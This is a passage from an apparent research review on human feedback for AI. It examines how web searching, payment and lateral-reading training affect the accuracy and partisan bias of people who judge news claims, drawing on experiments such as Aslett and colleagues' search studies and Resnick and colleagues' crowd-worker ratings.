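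Graham found no evidence that expressive responding was more common among strong partisans or more educated people. This is a reason not to assume that only some kinds of raters will respond to incentives, though it does not quite contradict Prior and colleagues, who measured political knowledge rather than education.

The 25% is an estimate of what these methods remove, which may differ from the amount of insincerity. It could understate insincerity, because a dollar may be too little to make a determined cheerleader give the other side's answer. It could also overstate it, because payment can encourage people to look up the answer. Graham avoided this second problem in a separate study by paying for correct economic forecasts, which nobody could look up. PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* reports that this study found no evidence of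 expressive responding.

An insincere answer damages human feedback as much as a sincere mistake does, but it should be easier to correct because the rater already has the right information.

If incentives removed a quarter of a 40-point gap, 30 points would remain, and the ratings would not necessarily be more accurate. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports four experiments in the United States and Israel in which people were less partisan in telling facts from opinions than their ordinary survey answers suggested, but no more accurate.

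Many people do not have the information they are asked for. In Prior and colleagues' surveys, payment raised the share of correct answers only from 32% to 37%, even though a fairly wide range of estimates counted as correct. Fewer than 3% of people could estimate the poverty rate to within one percentage point. Someone who has never learned that figure cannot work it out by thinking longer, even for pay.

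## What changes when people search the web before judging?

Someone who doesn't know the poverty rate can find it online in seconds, so a web search could correct mistakes that more thinking or payment cannot. In some experiments it has, even among people inclined to believe the falsehood. But in five experiments on popular news, people who searched before judging false articles were more likely to believe them. The effect depends largely on which pages the search returns, which depends partly on the words people type.

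### Five experiments on popular news

For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day, they picked the most popular new article from each of five groups of websites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear leaning. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, false/misleading, or impossible to determine. A panel of professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the correct answer.

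People who searched received fairly careful instructions to look for evidence from someone other than the article's author, use the best evidence they could find, and paste in a link to it. A developer might well give raters similar instructions.

In studies 1 and 5, some people searched the web and others did not. In studies 2, 3 and 4, each person judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Study 3 reused the articles from study 2 three to five months later, and study 4 used only articles about COVID-19. In study 5, a browser extension recorded the Google search results.

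| Study | People who judged false articles | Change in false articles called true | Change in true articles called true | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: separate groups | 1,748 | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points |
| 2: before and after | 1,010 | +7.1 points | +2.1 points | −5.0 points |
| 3: before and after, months later | 982 | +6.6 points | +4.7 points | −1.9 points |
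| 4: before and after, COVID-19 | 386 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points | −3.7 points |
| 5: separate groups, searches recorded | 1,072 | +10.7 points | +15.0 points | +4.3 points |

(The last column is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones. The changes for true articles in studies 2 and 4 were not statistically significant.)

All five increases in belief in false articles were statistically significant. In study 1, about 30% of people who did not search called a false article true, and searching raised that share by roughly a fifth.

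Searching mostly made people more likely to believe the articles they had read. In studies 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose a little more than belief in false ones, so discernment, the ability to tell the two apart, did not fall. In studies 2 to 4, belief in false articles rose more, and discernment fell. These changes in discernment are small, and a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that only the fall in study 2 is hard to explain by chance.

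Discernment fell in the three studies in which people gave a verdict before they searched. In study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Bago and colleagues also found that a first answer could make the final one worse, though their participants gave the first answer in a rush.

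The effect of searching also depended on an article's source. In study 5, searching raised belief in true articles by 23 points if they came from low-quality sites and by 9 points if they came from mainstream ones. In studies 2 to 4, it had no clear effect on true mainstream articles, perhaps because most people already believed them. In all five studies, belief rose more for true articles from low-quality sites than for false articles. Searching may therefore help people somewhat in judging articles from obscure sites, since other outlets are more likely to confirm a true story. But people often found apparent confirmation for false stories too.

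These figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Searching did less harm on the articles they most agreed were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only verdicts that would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, searching still raised belief in false articles, but in two of four studies the effect was no longer statistically significant. Second, in study 5, which had the largest effects, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group. The team attributes the dropout to an awkward browser extension and found no important differences between the people who finished in each group, but they may still have differed in ways that nobody measured.

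All the articles were also popular and, except in study 3, at most three days old when people judged them. Raters may more often see answers about older, better-documented disputes.

### Data voids

A data void is a search term for which most existing pages are unreliable, so searching for it returns unreliable pages. One article in study 5 claimed that COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates could bring an "engineered famine" to the United States. Reliable outlets write about famine, but they are unlikely to use that phrase. None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with 63% of those that included the full phrase.

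People are especially likely to land in a data void if they copy a headline. About 9% of the queries in study 5 consisted of the exact headline or web address of the article. Of the copied queries about false articles, 77% returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Some of these results were the original article, and excluding it lowered the figures to 57% and 18%.

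Low-quality sites often reuse one another's stories, so several pages may repeat a claim from a single source. This can mislead even someone who reasons well. In the earlier Bayesian example, Bob started at 0.2 and reached 0.87 after three independent reports supported the claim. If two of the reports had merely copied the third, he should have stopped at 0.43.

The quality of the search results predicted what people believed. People who searched were more likely to believe a false article than people who didn't if at least 10% of their results came from unreliable sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it. Aslett and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot establish cause, because they measured the quality of the search results after people had chosen their own queries. Someone who already found an article convincing might have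 been more likely to search for its headline.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 765 queries about false articles from the same study. People who reached the right verdict made an average of 1.8 queries, compared with 1.5 for those who did not. Their queries also shared fewer words with the headline and returned somewhat more reliable sites. Later queries tended to return better sites than earlier ones. These are again correlations, and sceptical people may simply search more.

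To test the effect of wording separately from the searcher's beliefs, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write queries about the same articles. Queries based on different parts of an article returned results of different quality, and weak first queries improved when the model was given the full page of results and rewrote them. This makes it more plausible that wording itself matters, rather than just reflecting what the searcher already thinks.

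Data voids are rare among searches as a whole. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran the same 1.4 million searches, which people had shared on social media, three times between October 2023 and September 2024. Their software classified 0.44% to 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids. But raters who check disputed claims may encounter them more often, because low-quality results were more common for queries containing words linked to conspiracy theories.

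Google used to warn people about some of these pages, but raters could not have relied on the warnings. In October 2023, a warning about low quality appeared on only about one in 5,000 of the pages that Robertson and colleagues collected. In August 2024, the warnings stopped appearing, although the quality of the results had hardly changed.

### Ideology and unreliable results

Partisans might encounter data voids more often when a false article suits their politics, because they use the article's vocabulary or click on familiar sources. The evidence for this in study 5 is weak. People were 3.7 percentage points more likely to see an unreliable site for each standard deviation of ideological match with the article, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The effect of low-quality results also did not differ significantly for people whose politics the article suited.

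The first of these tests had only about 500 judgments, so it could have missed a modest partisan difference. Still, both results fit the idea that misleading pages fool people in both parties. If so, searching could lead more people to believe false claims without widening the partisan gap. Suppose 60% of party A and 20% of party B believe a false claim, and searching adds 7 percentage points to each. The gap stays at 40 points, but in a pool split evenly between the parties, the share who believe the claim rises from 40% to 47%.

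The supply of misleading pages could still favour one party. Aslett and colleagues cite researchers who argue that American partisan media, particularly on the right, tend to repeat partisan statements whether or not they are true. If more pages support one party's falsehoods, searching could move raters from both parties towards that party's view. Recruiting equal numbers from each party would not correct this, because the error would come from the search results.

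### The narrow search effect

Even when search results are reliable, people may find only the evidence that matches their beliefs. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested two steps in this process across 21 studies with 9,906 participants. First, people type search terms that reflect what they already think, and then search engines return pages that closely match those terms.

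In the first step, 768 people stated their beliefs on six topics, including crime rates, nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who did not know the study's purpose rated the slant of every term. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms were slanted. Prior beliefs correlated weakly with slant on all six topics (0.13 to 0.24), explaining 2 to 6% of the variation.

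Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people slanted search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". After searching Google, people's beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The wording alone does not seem to explain this, because beliefs did not differ when 251 other people saw identical results under three different search terms for caffeine.

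Across four studies that asked about motives, only 5 to 11% of people said they chose a search term to confirm what they already believed. People may not always know or admit their motives, but the narrow search effect persisted when the researchers excluded those who gave this reason. Instructions to search honestly may therefore do little, since most people already think they are doing so.

The two researchers asked 751 people about caffeine before and after a web search. Half used their own search terms and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each point of initial difference between two people shrank to an average of 0.64 points if they had used their own terms and 0.55 points if they had used the shared phrase.

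On average, people's beliefs ended up closer together even when they chose their own search terms. Some of this would have happened without any search, because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice, and the experiment had no group that did not search to compare against. The slant of people's own search terms explained only about 7% of the link between their earlier and later beliefs. In this experiment, narrow searching slowed agreement a little.

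Caffeine is not a partisan issue, and Leung and Urminsky accept that people may resist new information more on polarised topics. They also measured which way people's beliefs moved, not whether those beliefs became more accurate. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people find information than of how often raters would reach the right answer.

### Broader results and chatbots

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the narrow search effect. Asking people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, though this study had only 130 participants. A prompt to imagine the results of the opposite search worked better when people saw it before searching. It cut the difference between people assigned to search for caffeine's benefits and those assigned its risks from 1.7 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, a useful reduction for one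 extra instruction, though about half the effect remained.

Changing the search results people saw had a clearer effect than asking them to search again. In one study, 770 people wrote their own search terms about age and thinking ability, a topic chosen because of the debate over President Biden's age. Some saw the ordinary Google results, while others unknowingly saw a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture had more positive beliefs about how thinking changes with age, averaging 3.9 compared with 3.3. They found the results just as useful and relevant as the other group did.

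The wording of questions to a chatbot also affected people's beliefs. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had given to slanted queries. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, the beliefs of people who saw answers to opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

In a later study, 793 people typed their own questions about age and mental ability into a custom chatbot. One version had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover several perspectives. Beliefs averaged 3.4 with the first version and 4.0 with the second, and people rated both versions' answers equally useful. Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4 at the time, sometimes broadened a query by itself, turning "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and cons, but slanted queries about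 caffeine still affected people's beliefs.

These models are several generations old, and how chatbots compare with search engines is a separate question. But the studies show that developers can influence users' beliefs by making a system's answers broader or narrower, even if users type the same words.

A broader search can return an even mix of results that, like a balanced AI answer, gives a wrong answer too much space. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broadening a search can expose some people to misinformation they would have avoided with their own search terms.

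### Do partisans see different search results?

Partisans seem to use different words when they search. Leung and Urminsky found that, between the 2020 presidential election and the inauguration, people in more Republican states searched more for "Trump won" or "Trump win" relative to the same phrases about Biden. The correlation with the Republican share of the vote was 0.53. The study compared states, so it cannot show who made the searches or what they believed afterwards.

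In *Searching for Affirmation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2025) asked undergraduates at one university to look for information about the legality of abortion. Students with opposing attitudes searched with different words and received different Google results, which tended to match their attitudes. The difference shrank but did not disappear when the team removed the tailoring of results to each user, so the students' own words were partly responsible.

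Other audits have found less separation. According to *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), Trielli and Diakopoulos found a "mainstreaming effect", in which people with different ideologies used different queries about politics but got highly similar results. Another audit found that how much partisan or unreliable news users engaged with depended more on their own choices than on what Google showed them.

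These findings can all be true if the effect of wording depends on the topic. Differently worded queries about a candidate may return the same large news sites, while organisations on each side of the abortion debate publish pages in their own vocabulary. Whether abortion should be legal is also largely a question of values, so different results on that topic show that partisans may read different arguments, but not that either group ends up with false beliefs.

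### False claims that search corrected

The most encouraging evidence comes from Japan. In *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) tested whether searching the web corrects the false belief that Zainichi Koreans, long-term Korean residents of Japan, make up more than 20% of the country's welfare recipients. The share is about 1.7%, according to official figures. In the first experiment, 510 people searched the web for five to ten minutes. Half looked up this claim, and half looked up an unrelated one about online shopping.

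Searching lowered belief in the welfare claim from 38% to 26%. The team also asked how people felt about South Korea, because those who disliked it were more inclined to believe the claim. Their statistical model gives these estimates for people with colder and warmer feelings than average:

| | Searched for something else | Searched for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Colder feelings towards South Korea | 50% believed it | 26% believed it |
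| Warmer feelings towards South Korea | 23% believed it | 25% believed it |
| Gap | 27 points | 2 points |

Almost all the improvement came from the people most inclined to believe the claim, so the gap nearly disappeared. Kobayashi and colleagues had instead expected searching to strengthen the belief among people who disliked South Korea, because those people would look for support for it.

A second experiment with 2,189 people tested whether the goal of a search changed its effect on belief. One group received the original instructions to find out whether the claim was true. A second had to look for information that was as accurate as possible, a third for information that was as "agreeable as possible", and a fourth for something unrelated to the claim. Belief was 43% in the fourth group. It was 7 points lower with the original instructions, 10 points lower with the accuracy instructions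 and 15 points lower with the agreeable instructions. The gap in belief between people with colder and warmer feelings was about 16 points without a relevant search and 3 points or less with one.

The result for agreeable information is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who want to confirm a belief will manage to do so online. But the instruction may not have created a strong wish to confirm anything, and Kobayashi and colleagues note that researchers have no established method for creating one. Their participants' general dislike of a country may also be easier to overcome than loyalty to a party.

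Most participants named a neutral, factual website as the most informative. Those who named a site hostile to Zainichi Koreans were more likely to start believing the claim than to stop. Although searching corrected the false figure, it also made people feel slightly colder towards Koreans on average, probably because they came across hostile pages. In human feedback, a rater who searches might likewise become more accurate about one claim but more receptive to the next rumour about the same group.

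In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, Kessler and Humprecht (2023) showed 106 people in Switzerland a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines and then let them search the web for as long as they liked. The average search lasted 17 minutes and included about six queries. After searching, people rated the video's content as less credible, with scores falling from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. Many of their queries were about deaths, risks or side effects, but only about 8% of the pages they read contained completely false information.

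The slant of these queries did not depend on people's prior attitudes to vaccination, which seems to contradict the narrow search effect. But a sample this small could easily miss correlations as weak as most of those Leung and Urminsky found. The study also had no group that watched the video without searching, and only 14 participants were unvaccinated. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the Japanese experiments are that searching corrects people inclined to believe a falsehood.

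### Why the results differ

| | Aslett and colleagues | Kobayashi and colleagues | Kessler and Humprecht |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Popular news articles, mostly a few days old | One widespread false statistic | Vaccine videos up to six months old |
| Starting point for the search | An article with a distinctive headline | A short statement with a number | A video with named people and studies |
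| What people found | 38% saw at least one unreliable site when checking false articles | Mostly neutral, factual sites | Mostly neutral pages, few of them false |
| Effect on belief | False articles gained belief | The false claim lost belief, mainly among people inclined to accept it | The videos lost some credibility |

The age of a claim cannot be the whole explanation, because in study 3 searching did almost as much harm after several months as in the first two days. A more likely reason is that fact-checkers never examine most false stories, whereas anyone could compare the Japanese welfare claim with official statistics. A precise number is also easier to check than an article's central claim, which may mislead by leaving things out.

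This would make searching more useful for some AI answers than others. A rater checking last year's murder rate can look for an official figure, but one checking a new rumour may find only pages that repeat it, particularly if the AI answer uses the rumour's own phrase and the rater searches for it. None of these experiments tested ratings of AI answers, so it is unclear how often raters would search this way.

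The Japanese participants also had to spend at least five minutes on the task, while Aslett and colleagues set no minimum. A longer search might have given people time to get past the first misleading pages. But neither team randomly assigned people to short or long searches. Their experiments compare searching with not searching, so they cannot show whether a rater given ten minutes to search will judge better than one given two.

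## Does training in lateral reading help, and does it work across party lines?

Training in lateral reading usually makes people better at judging websites, but the main trials do not show whether it works equally well for people of different parties. In a representative German sample, the gains were small, and after two weeks the trained groups no longer did measurably better than the untrained group.

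Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out from other sites who is behind it before trusting its content. It gives people something better to search for than the words of a headline, so it might prevent some of the harm Aslett and colleagues found when people searched without training.

### What fact-checkers do differently

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites and look up answers to political questions. Participants could go anywhere on the web and thought aloud as they worked.

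In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American doctors' groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred, and it split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians would not choose between them, and 60% of the students chose the College.

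Another task was to judge minimumwage.com, a site with an article arguing that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and reduce jobs in the United States. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls the research it sponsors nonpartisan. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the site and the institute.

Participants also had to find out who paid for *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit against job protection for teachers. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

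| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Time to find the institute behind the wage site | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Score for judging the wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
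| Time to find who paid for the lawsuit | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Score for the lawsuit answer (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

(The first row leaves out two historians and nine students who never left the page. Most historians and students needed a hint after five minutes to find the institute.)

The historians and students mostly looked at things a site's owner controls, such as its name, logo, layout and .org address. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, and several took them as a sign that it was trustworthy. Close reading could not reveal the public relations firm, because neither the wage site nor the institute's site mentioned it. The fact-checkers learned more while reading less of each page, because they checked what other people had written about a site, which its owner has much less control over.

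The study was small, with ten fact-checkers, and they differed from the other participants in more than their method. For example, they already knew that Daily Kos is liberal and the Daily Caller conservative. Two of the historians also worked much as the fact-checkers did. The study therefore shows what skilled people do, but not whether teaching others the same method would make them as good.

### The procedure on a slanted site

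The method has four steps:

1. Leave the page after a quick look, and open a new tab.
2. Ask who is behind the page, by searching for the organisation rather than the claim.
3. Read down the search results before clicking on any of them, which Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint.
4. Return to the page knowing who produced it, or drop it and use a better source.

One fact-checker's work on minimumwage.com is an example of lateral reading. She looked at the article for six seconds, clicked on "About" and saw the name of the institute. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, found its description of itself "profoundly not helpful", and searched Google for its name after a little over half a minute.

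She skipped the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a reference site that described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm. SourceWatch quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the address and seen no sign of an institute's office. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched that page for the institute's name to confirm the quotation. She went back to the wage site only after these checks, a little over two minutes after she started.

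A historian who tried the same approach failed at the second step. She typed the site's name as separate words, without quotation marks, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" to the search did not help, so she went back to reading the site. Training-style interventions had limited impact in a study by Elsweiler and colleagues, who suggest that a search page designed to make people review the results thoroughly could help them write better queries.

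Teachers often use a version of lateral reading called SIFT, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) spells out as Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage, and Trace claims to their original context. The last two steps matter for raters because knowing who is behind a page does not settle whether its claims are true. A restaurant lobby, for example, may be right about the price of a hamburger in Denmark. An AI answer does not have an owner with a hidden interest the way a website does, so raters would use lateral reading mainly on the pages the answer cites and on search results.

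### Trials with students

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest classroom test, which took place across an urban school district. High school teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. Their students improved significantly at judging online content compared with students in matched classes without the lessons.

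*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) studied a civics course at a public university in the northeastern United States. Four instructors each taught at least one class with lateral reading lessons and one without, for a total of 136 trained and 94 untrained students. The trained students had six class sessions and up to three online assignments, and much of their practice was on immigration. Afterwards, all the students said how much they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why.

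| Type of content | Trained students who searched and judged correctly | Untrained students who did so |
|---|---|---|
| News story | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Health or science article | 24.3% | 0% |
| Post or video from an interest group | 14.2% | 1.2% |

The training clearly changed what students did, but the table overstates how much more accurate it made them. An answer counted as correct only if the student's explanation showed that they had looked at another source, so a student who rightly distrusted a page without leaving it did not count. Even the trained students met this standard on only about one of the four problems on average.

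Interest-group content most resembles a contested political claim. Some students saw a tweet from the progressive group MoveOn saying that most gun owners favored candidates who support background checks, and others saw a coal-industry video. The answer key accepted any level of trust except "very low" and "very high", yet few trained students both searched and gave an acceptable answer. News stories were significantly easier, but the differences among the other three types may be due to chance.

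In *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021), 87 students took four one-hour modules within an online nutrition course. Their average score on a test of judging sources rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. For one question, students judged whether a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source on global warming. Three students left the site to check it before the modules, and 67 did afterwards.

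But only 36 of those 67 correctly questioned the site's credibility. The other 31 looked elsewhere but still trusted the site or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. Teaching people to leave the page seems to be much easier than teaching them to draw the right conclusion from what they find. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement might have come from taking a similar test twice.

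### Trials with adults

Raters are usually adults who would get at most a short lesson, so online experiments are closer to their situation than a school course. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* randomly assigned 1,336 people to one of five short lessons or to a comparison group. Some lessons gave general warnings about misinformation or advice on correcting other people. Others taught people to look for warning signs in the content itself, such as odd formatting, or to consult outside sources.

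Looking for warning signs made people more sceptical of both true and false news, while consulting outside sources made them trust true news more and false news less. This difference would matter in human feedback, because raters who become suspicious of everything will mark down correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The strictest test so far is a German study, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, published in July 2026. It randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults to learn lateral reading, to learn how to search for evidence about a specific claim, or to a control group. The search lesson is closer to what a rater does with an AI answer that cites no sources.

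Both lessons slightly improved discernment, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. The lesson on lateral reading lowered people's trust in untrustworthy outlets on average, while the lesson on searching raised their trust in trustworthy ones. Neither lesson appeared to make people worse at telling true from false.

After two weeks, the trained groups no longer did measurably better than the control group. Discernment had improved in every group, so the trained participants had not necessarily forgotten the lesson. The control group may have learned something from taking the test. Either way, a developer who gives raters one short lesson should not count on a lasting advantage.

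The effects of other training have lasted longer in some places. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) describes a trial of general media-literacy advice in the United States and India. The advice improved discernment in a representative American sample and in a highly educated Indian one, but had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Several weeks later, only the Americans still showed a gain.

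*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of training in source evaluation, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest average effect (0.55 across 14 studies), but its margin of error overlapped with those of the other methods.

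In the meta-analysis, as in the nutrition course, training improved how people searched more than it improved their judgments of credibility (0.51 versus 0.29 standard deviations). The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Most of the studies took place in schools and universities. The five that did not are the closest to training paid raters, and their average effect was 0.31 standard deviations.

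### The missing test by party

None of these trials reports, among its main results, whether training helped one party more than another or worked better on claims that suited people's politics. The summaries of the high school study and the five-lesson experiment give only overall effects. Brodsky and colleagues asked students about their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and parents' education, but their table of student characteristics doesn't include party. The nutrition-course study likewise describes its students by race, ethnicity and gender. Both studies used politically slanted material, but without data on the students' politics, we can't compare how much each party's supporters learned.

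Fendt and colleagues checked whether the effect of training varied with country, age, gender, education and many features of the lessons, but they didn't check whether it varied with politics. Some trials measure political views but use them only to adjust the overall result. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026), a trial of a lesson on tracing the origin of photographs, lists ideology among its adjustments. Adjusting for ideology can make the estimate of the average effect more precise, but it doesn't show whether the effect differs between liberals and conservatives.

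An average gain can hide a growing gap between the parties. Suppose discernment is 40 points in party A and 30 points in party B, and training raises the average by 5 points. If both parties gain 5 points, the gap stays at 10. If party A gains 10 points and party B gains nothing, the gap doubles to 20. Both cases would count as the same success in the trials so far.

Researchers could run the missing test by comparing how much political fit affects the judgments of trained and untrained people. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of news judgments, found that political fit had no significant effect on discernment across 31 samples but did affect how sceptical people were. Training could therefore improve discernment without reducing partisan bias, and a trial that measured only discernment would not detect the remaining bias.

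The German trial compared supporters of different parties only before the training, when supporters of populist radical-right parties had the lowest discernment. This comparison was exploratory, not a planned main test, and the published abstract does not report whether these supporters gained more or less from the lessons. They may have had the most room to improve, or been the least willing to trust search results.

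*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found a similar difference between the American parties, which remained when the statements were politically balanced. Weak Republicans did better than strong ones, while strong Democrats did better than weak ones. The reasons for such differences are less clear. Christner, Makhortykh and Gil-Lopez (2025), in *Populist radical-right attitudes, media trust, and social media reliance*, point out that researchers know little about whether radical-right attitudes lead people to see more disinformation online.

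Training in lateral reading might help liberals more than conservatives, though no trial described here settles this. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, a study of paying people for correct answers, notes that other interventions against misinformation tend to have larger effects on liberals. Payment seemed to help conservatives more, though the evidence for that difference was weak. If training in lateral reading also helped liberals more, it could make a mixed group of raters more accurate while widening the partisan gap.

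### Reference sources that partisans do not share

Lateral reading requires people to check an unfamiliar source against one they can trust, which is a problem if they disagree about which sources to trust. When one fact-checker looked up the American College of Pediatricians, he started with Wikipedia. Its article cited *The Boston Globe*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Southern Poverty Law Center, which has called the College a hate group. A conservative could reasonably see the last two as political opponents of the College rather than neutral sources. Since most Republicans think fact-checkers favor one side and few have confidence in journalists, telling them to consult fact-checks or large newspapers may not persuade them.

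The scoring in Wineburg and McGrew's study has a similar weakness. In the lawsuit task, one student quickly found Welch's name on a site run by a teachers' union. The answer was right, but finding it through a "questionable source" earned only one point out of four, while finding it in a newspaper such as the *Los Angeles Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* earned three. The fact-checkers' lead on this task therefore reflects which sources they used and whether they confirmed the answer, as well as whether they got it right.

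The best reply is that people can often agree on who is behind a page even if they disagree about almost everything else. One historian learned about the College from Breitbart, a conservative site whose headline quoted the group calling a ruling on same-sex marriage a "tragic day for America's children". He concluded that the College was "heavily ideological". Breitbart and the Southern Poverty Law Center have opposing views of the group, but a reader of either would learn that it campaigns on family and sexuality. In the lawsuit task, *The Washington Post* named the same funder as the union did.

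Readers can also use a reference source without trusting it. After the civics course, trained students used Wikipedia more than untrained students did, but did not trust it significantly more. They could treat it as a list of links to follow, as the fact-checker did when she went from SourceWatch to the radio story.

This reply works for who produced a page, but it is weaker on whether to believe it. Two raters could both learn that the College opposes adoption by same-sex couples, and one might then trust it less and the other more. A historian who never left the College's page accepted its article partly because it was an opinion piece "that I agree with". Learning who had written it might not have changed her mind. In the German trial, lateral reading did lower trust in untrustworthy outlets on average, so many people must have accepted what they were taught, but that average could include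 a group that rejected it.

### The use of time

The fact-checkers were much quicker than the others on the bullying and wage sites but slowest on the lawsuit, where they took 26 seconds longer than the students. They spent the extra time reading the search results and confirming the answer. One studied the results for nearly 20 seconds before her first click, found Welch's name on Wikipedia 50 seconds into the task, and then confirmed it in *The Washington Post*.

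Other people spent far longer on things that could not help them. One student played with an interactive map on the wage site for two minutes, longer than he had spent on the article. A historian spent nearly three minutes on a court document that never mentioned Welch, and ran out of time without finding him. Wineburg and McGrew think everyone would have reached better conclusions with an hour for each task, but they did not test this, and three historians spent the whole wage task on the site itself.

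Training also takes time, and half of the courses that Fendt and colleagues reviewed lasted 90 minutes or more. Trained people may then search more often as well as differently, because both trained groups in the German trial appeared to look up more information. Lateral reading adds a minute or two for a rater who would otherwise not have searched at all. If a rater already has ten minutes per answer, it mostly shifts time from reading the page itself to finding out who wrote it and whether any independent source confirms its claims.

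## What did research do to the ratings of liberal and conservative crowd workers?

Research brought the ratings of liberals and conservatives closer together, and raters who did their own searches also had average ratings closer to journalists' judgments. But agreement between the two groups barely changed on one of the two sets of articles. On political articles, liberals and conservatives agreed more after research but got no closer to the journalists.

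The experiment by Resnick and colleagues is the most direct evidence on research time and partisan bias. They recruited raters by their politics, had some of them do research, and measured both their agreement and accuracy. The main lateral-reading trials did not compare the parties.

### Agreement between liberals and conservatives

For each of about 370 articles, the team collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives. Some raters only read the article. Others searched the web for evidence before rating it, or reviewed links that earlier raters from across the political spectrum had found.

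Facebook supplied 207 of the articles, favoring ones that were widely shared, covered civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. The rest were popular articles from mainstream and low-quality websites on the left and right.

To measure agreement, the team averaged each group's ratings of each article, then correlated the liberal and conservative averages across the articles.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Links from other raters |
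|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Second set | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better, so it helps to convert these correlations into comparisons. Suppose someone picks two political articles at random and uses each group's average ratings to decide which is more misleading. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, the liberal and conservative choices would differ for about 26% of pairs without research and 20% after raters had searched. For all articles, disagreement would fall from 19% of pairs to 16% with searching and 14% with shared links.

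By a rough calculation, the overall rise from 0.82 to 0.88 is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between searching and reviewing links are small enough to be due to chance, and searching did slightly better on political articles.

Searching made no difference to agreement in the second set, which included mainstream articles that both groups may have found easy to tell apart from the rest. On 98 articles from fringe websites, agreement rose from 0.69 without research to 0.73 with searching and 0.79 with shared links, though the sample is too small to support firm conclusions about these differences.

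A correlation can also hide a constant gap between the groups. If liberals rate three articles 3, 5 and 7 for how misleading they are, and conservatives rate them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though conservatives are a point more lenient. This gap would not matter much when raters compare two answers, because both groups would choose the same one, but it would matter if a developer rejected every answer with a score above 4. A concordance effect does lower the correlation, because raters who go easy only on articles that suit their own party change the order of the articles.

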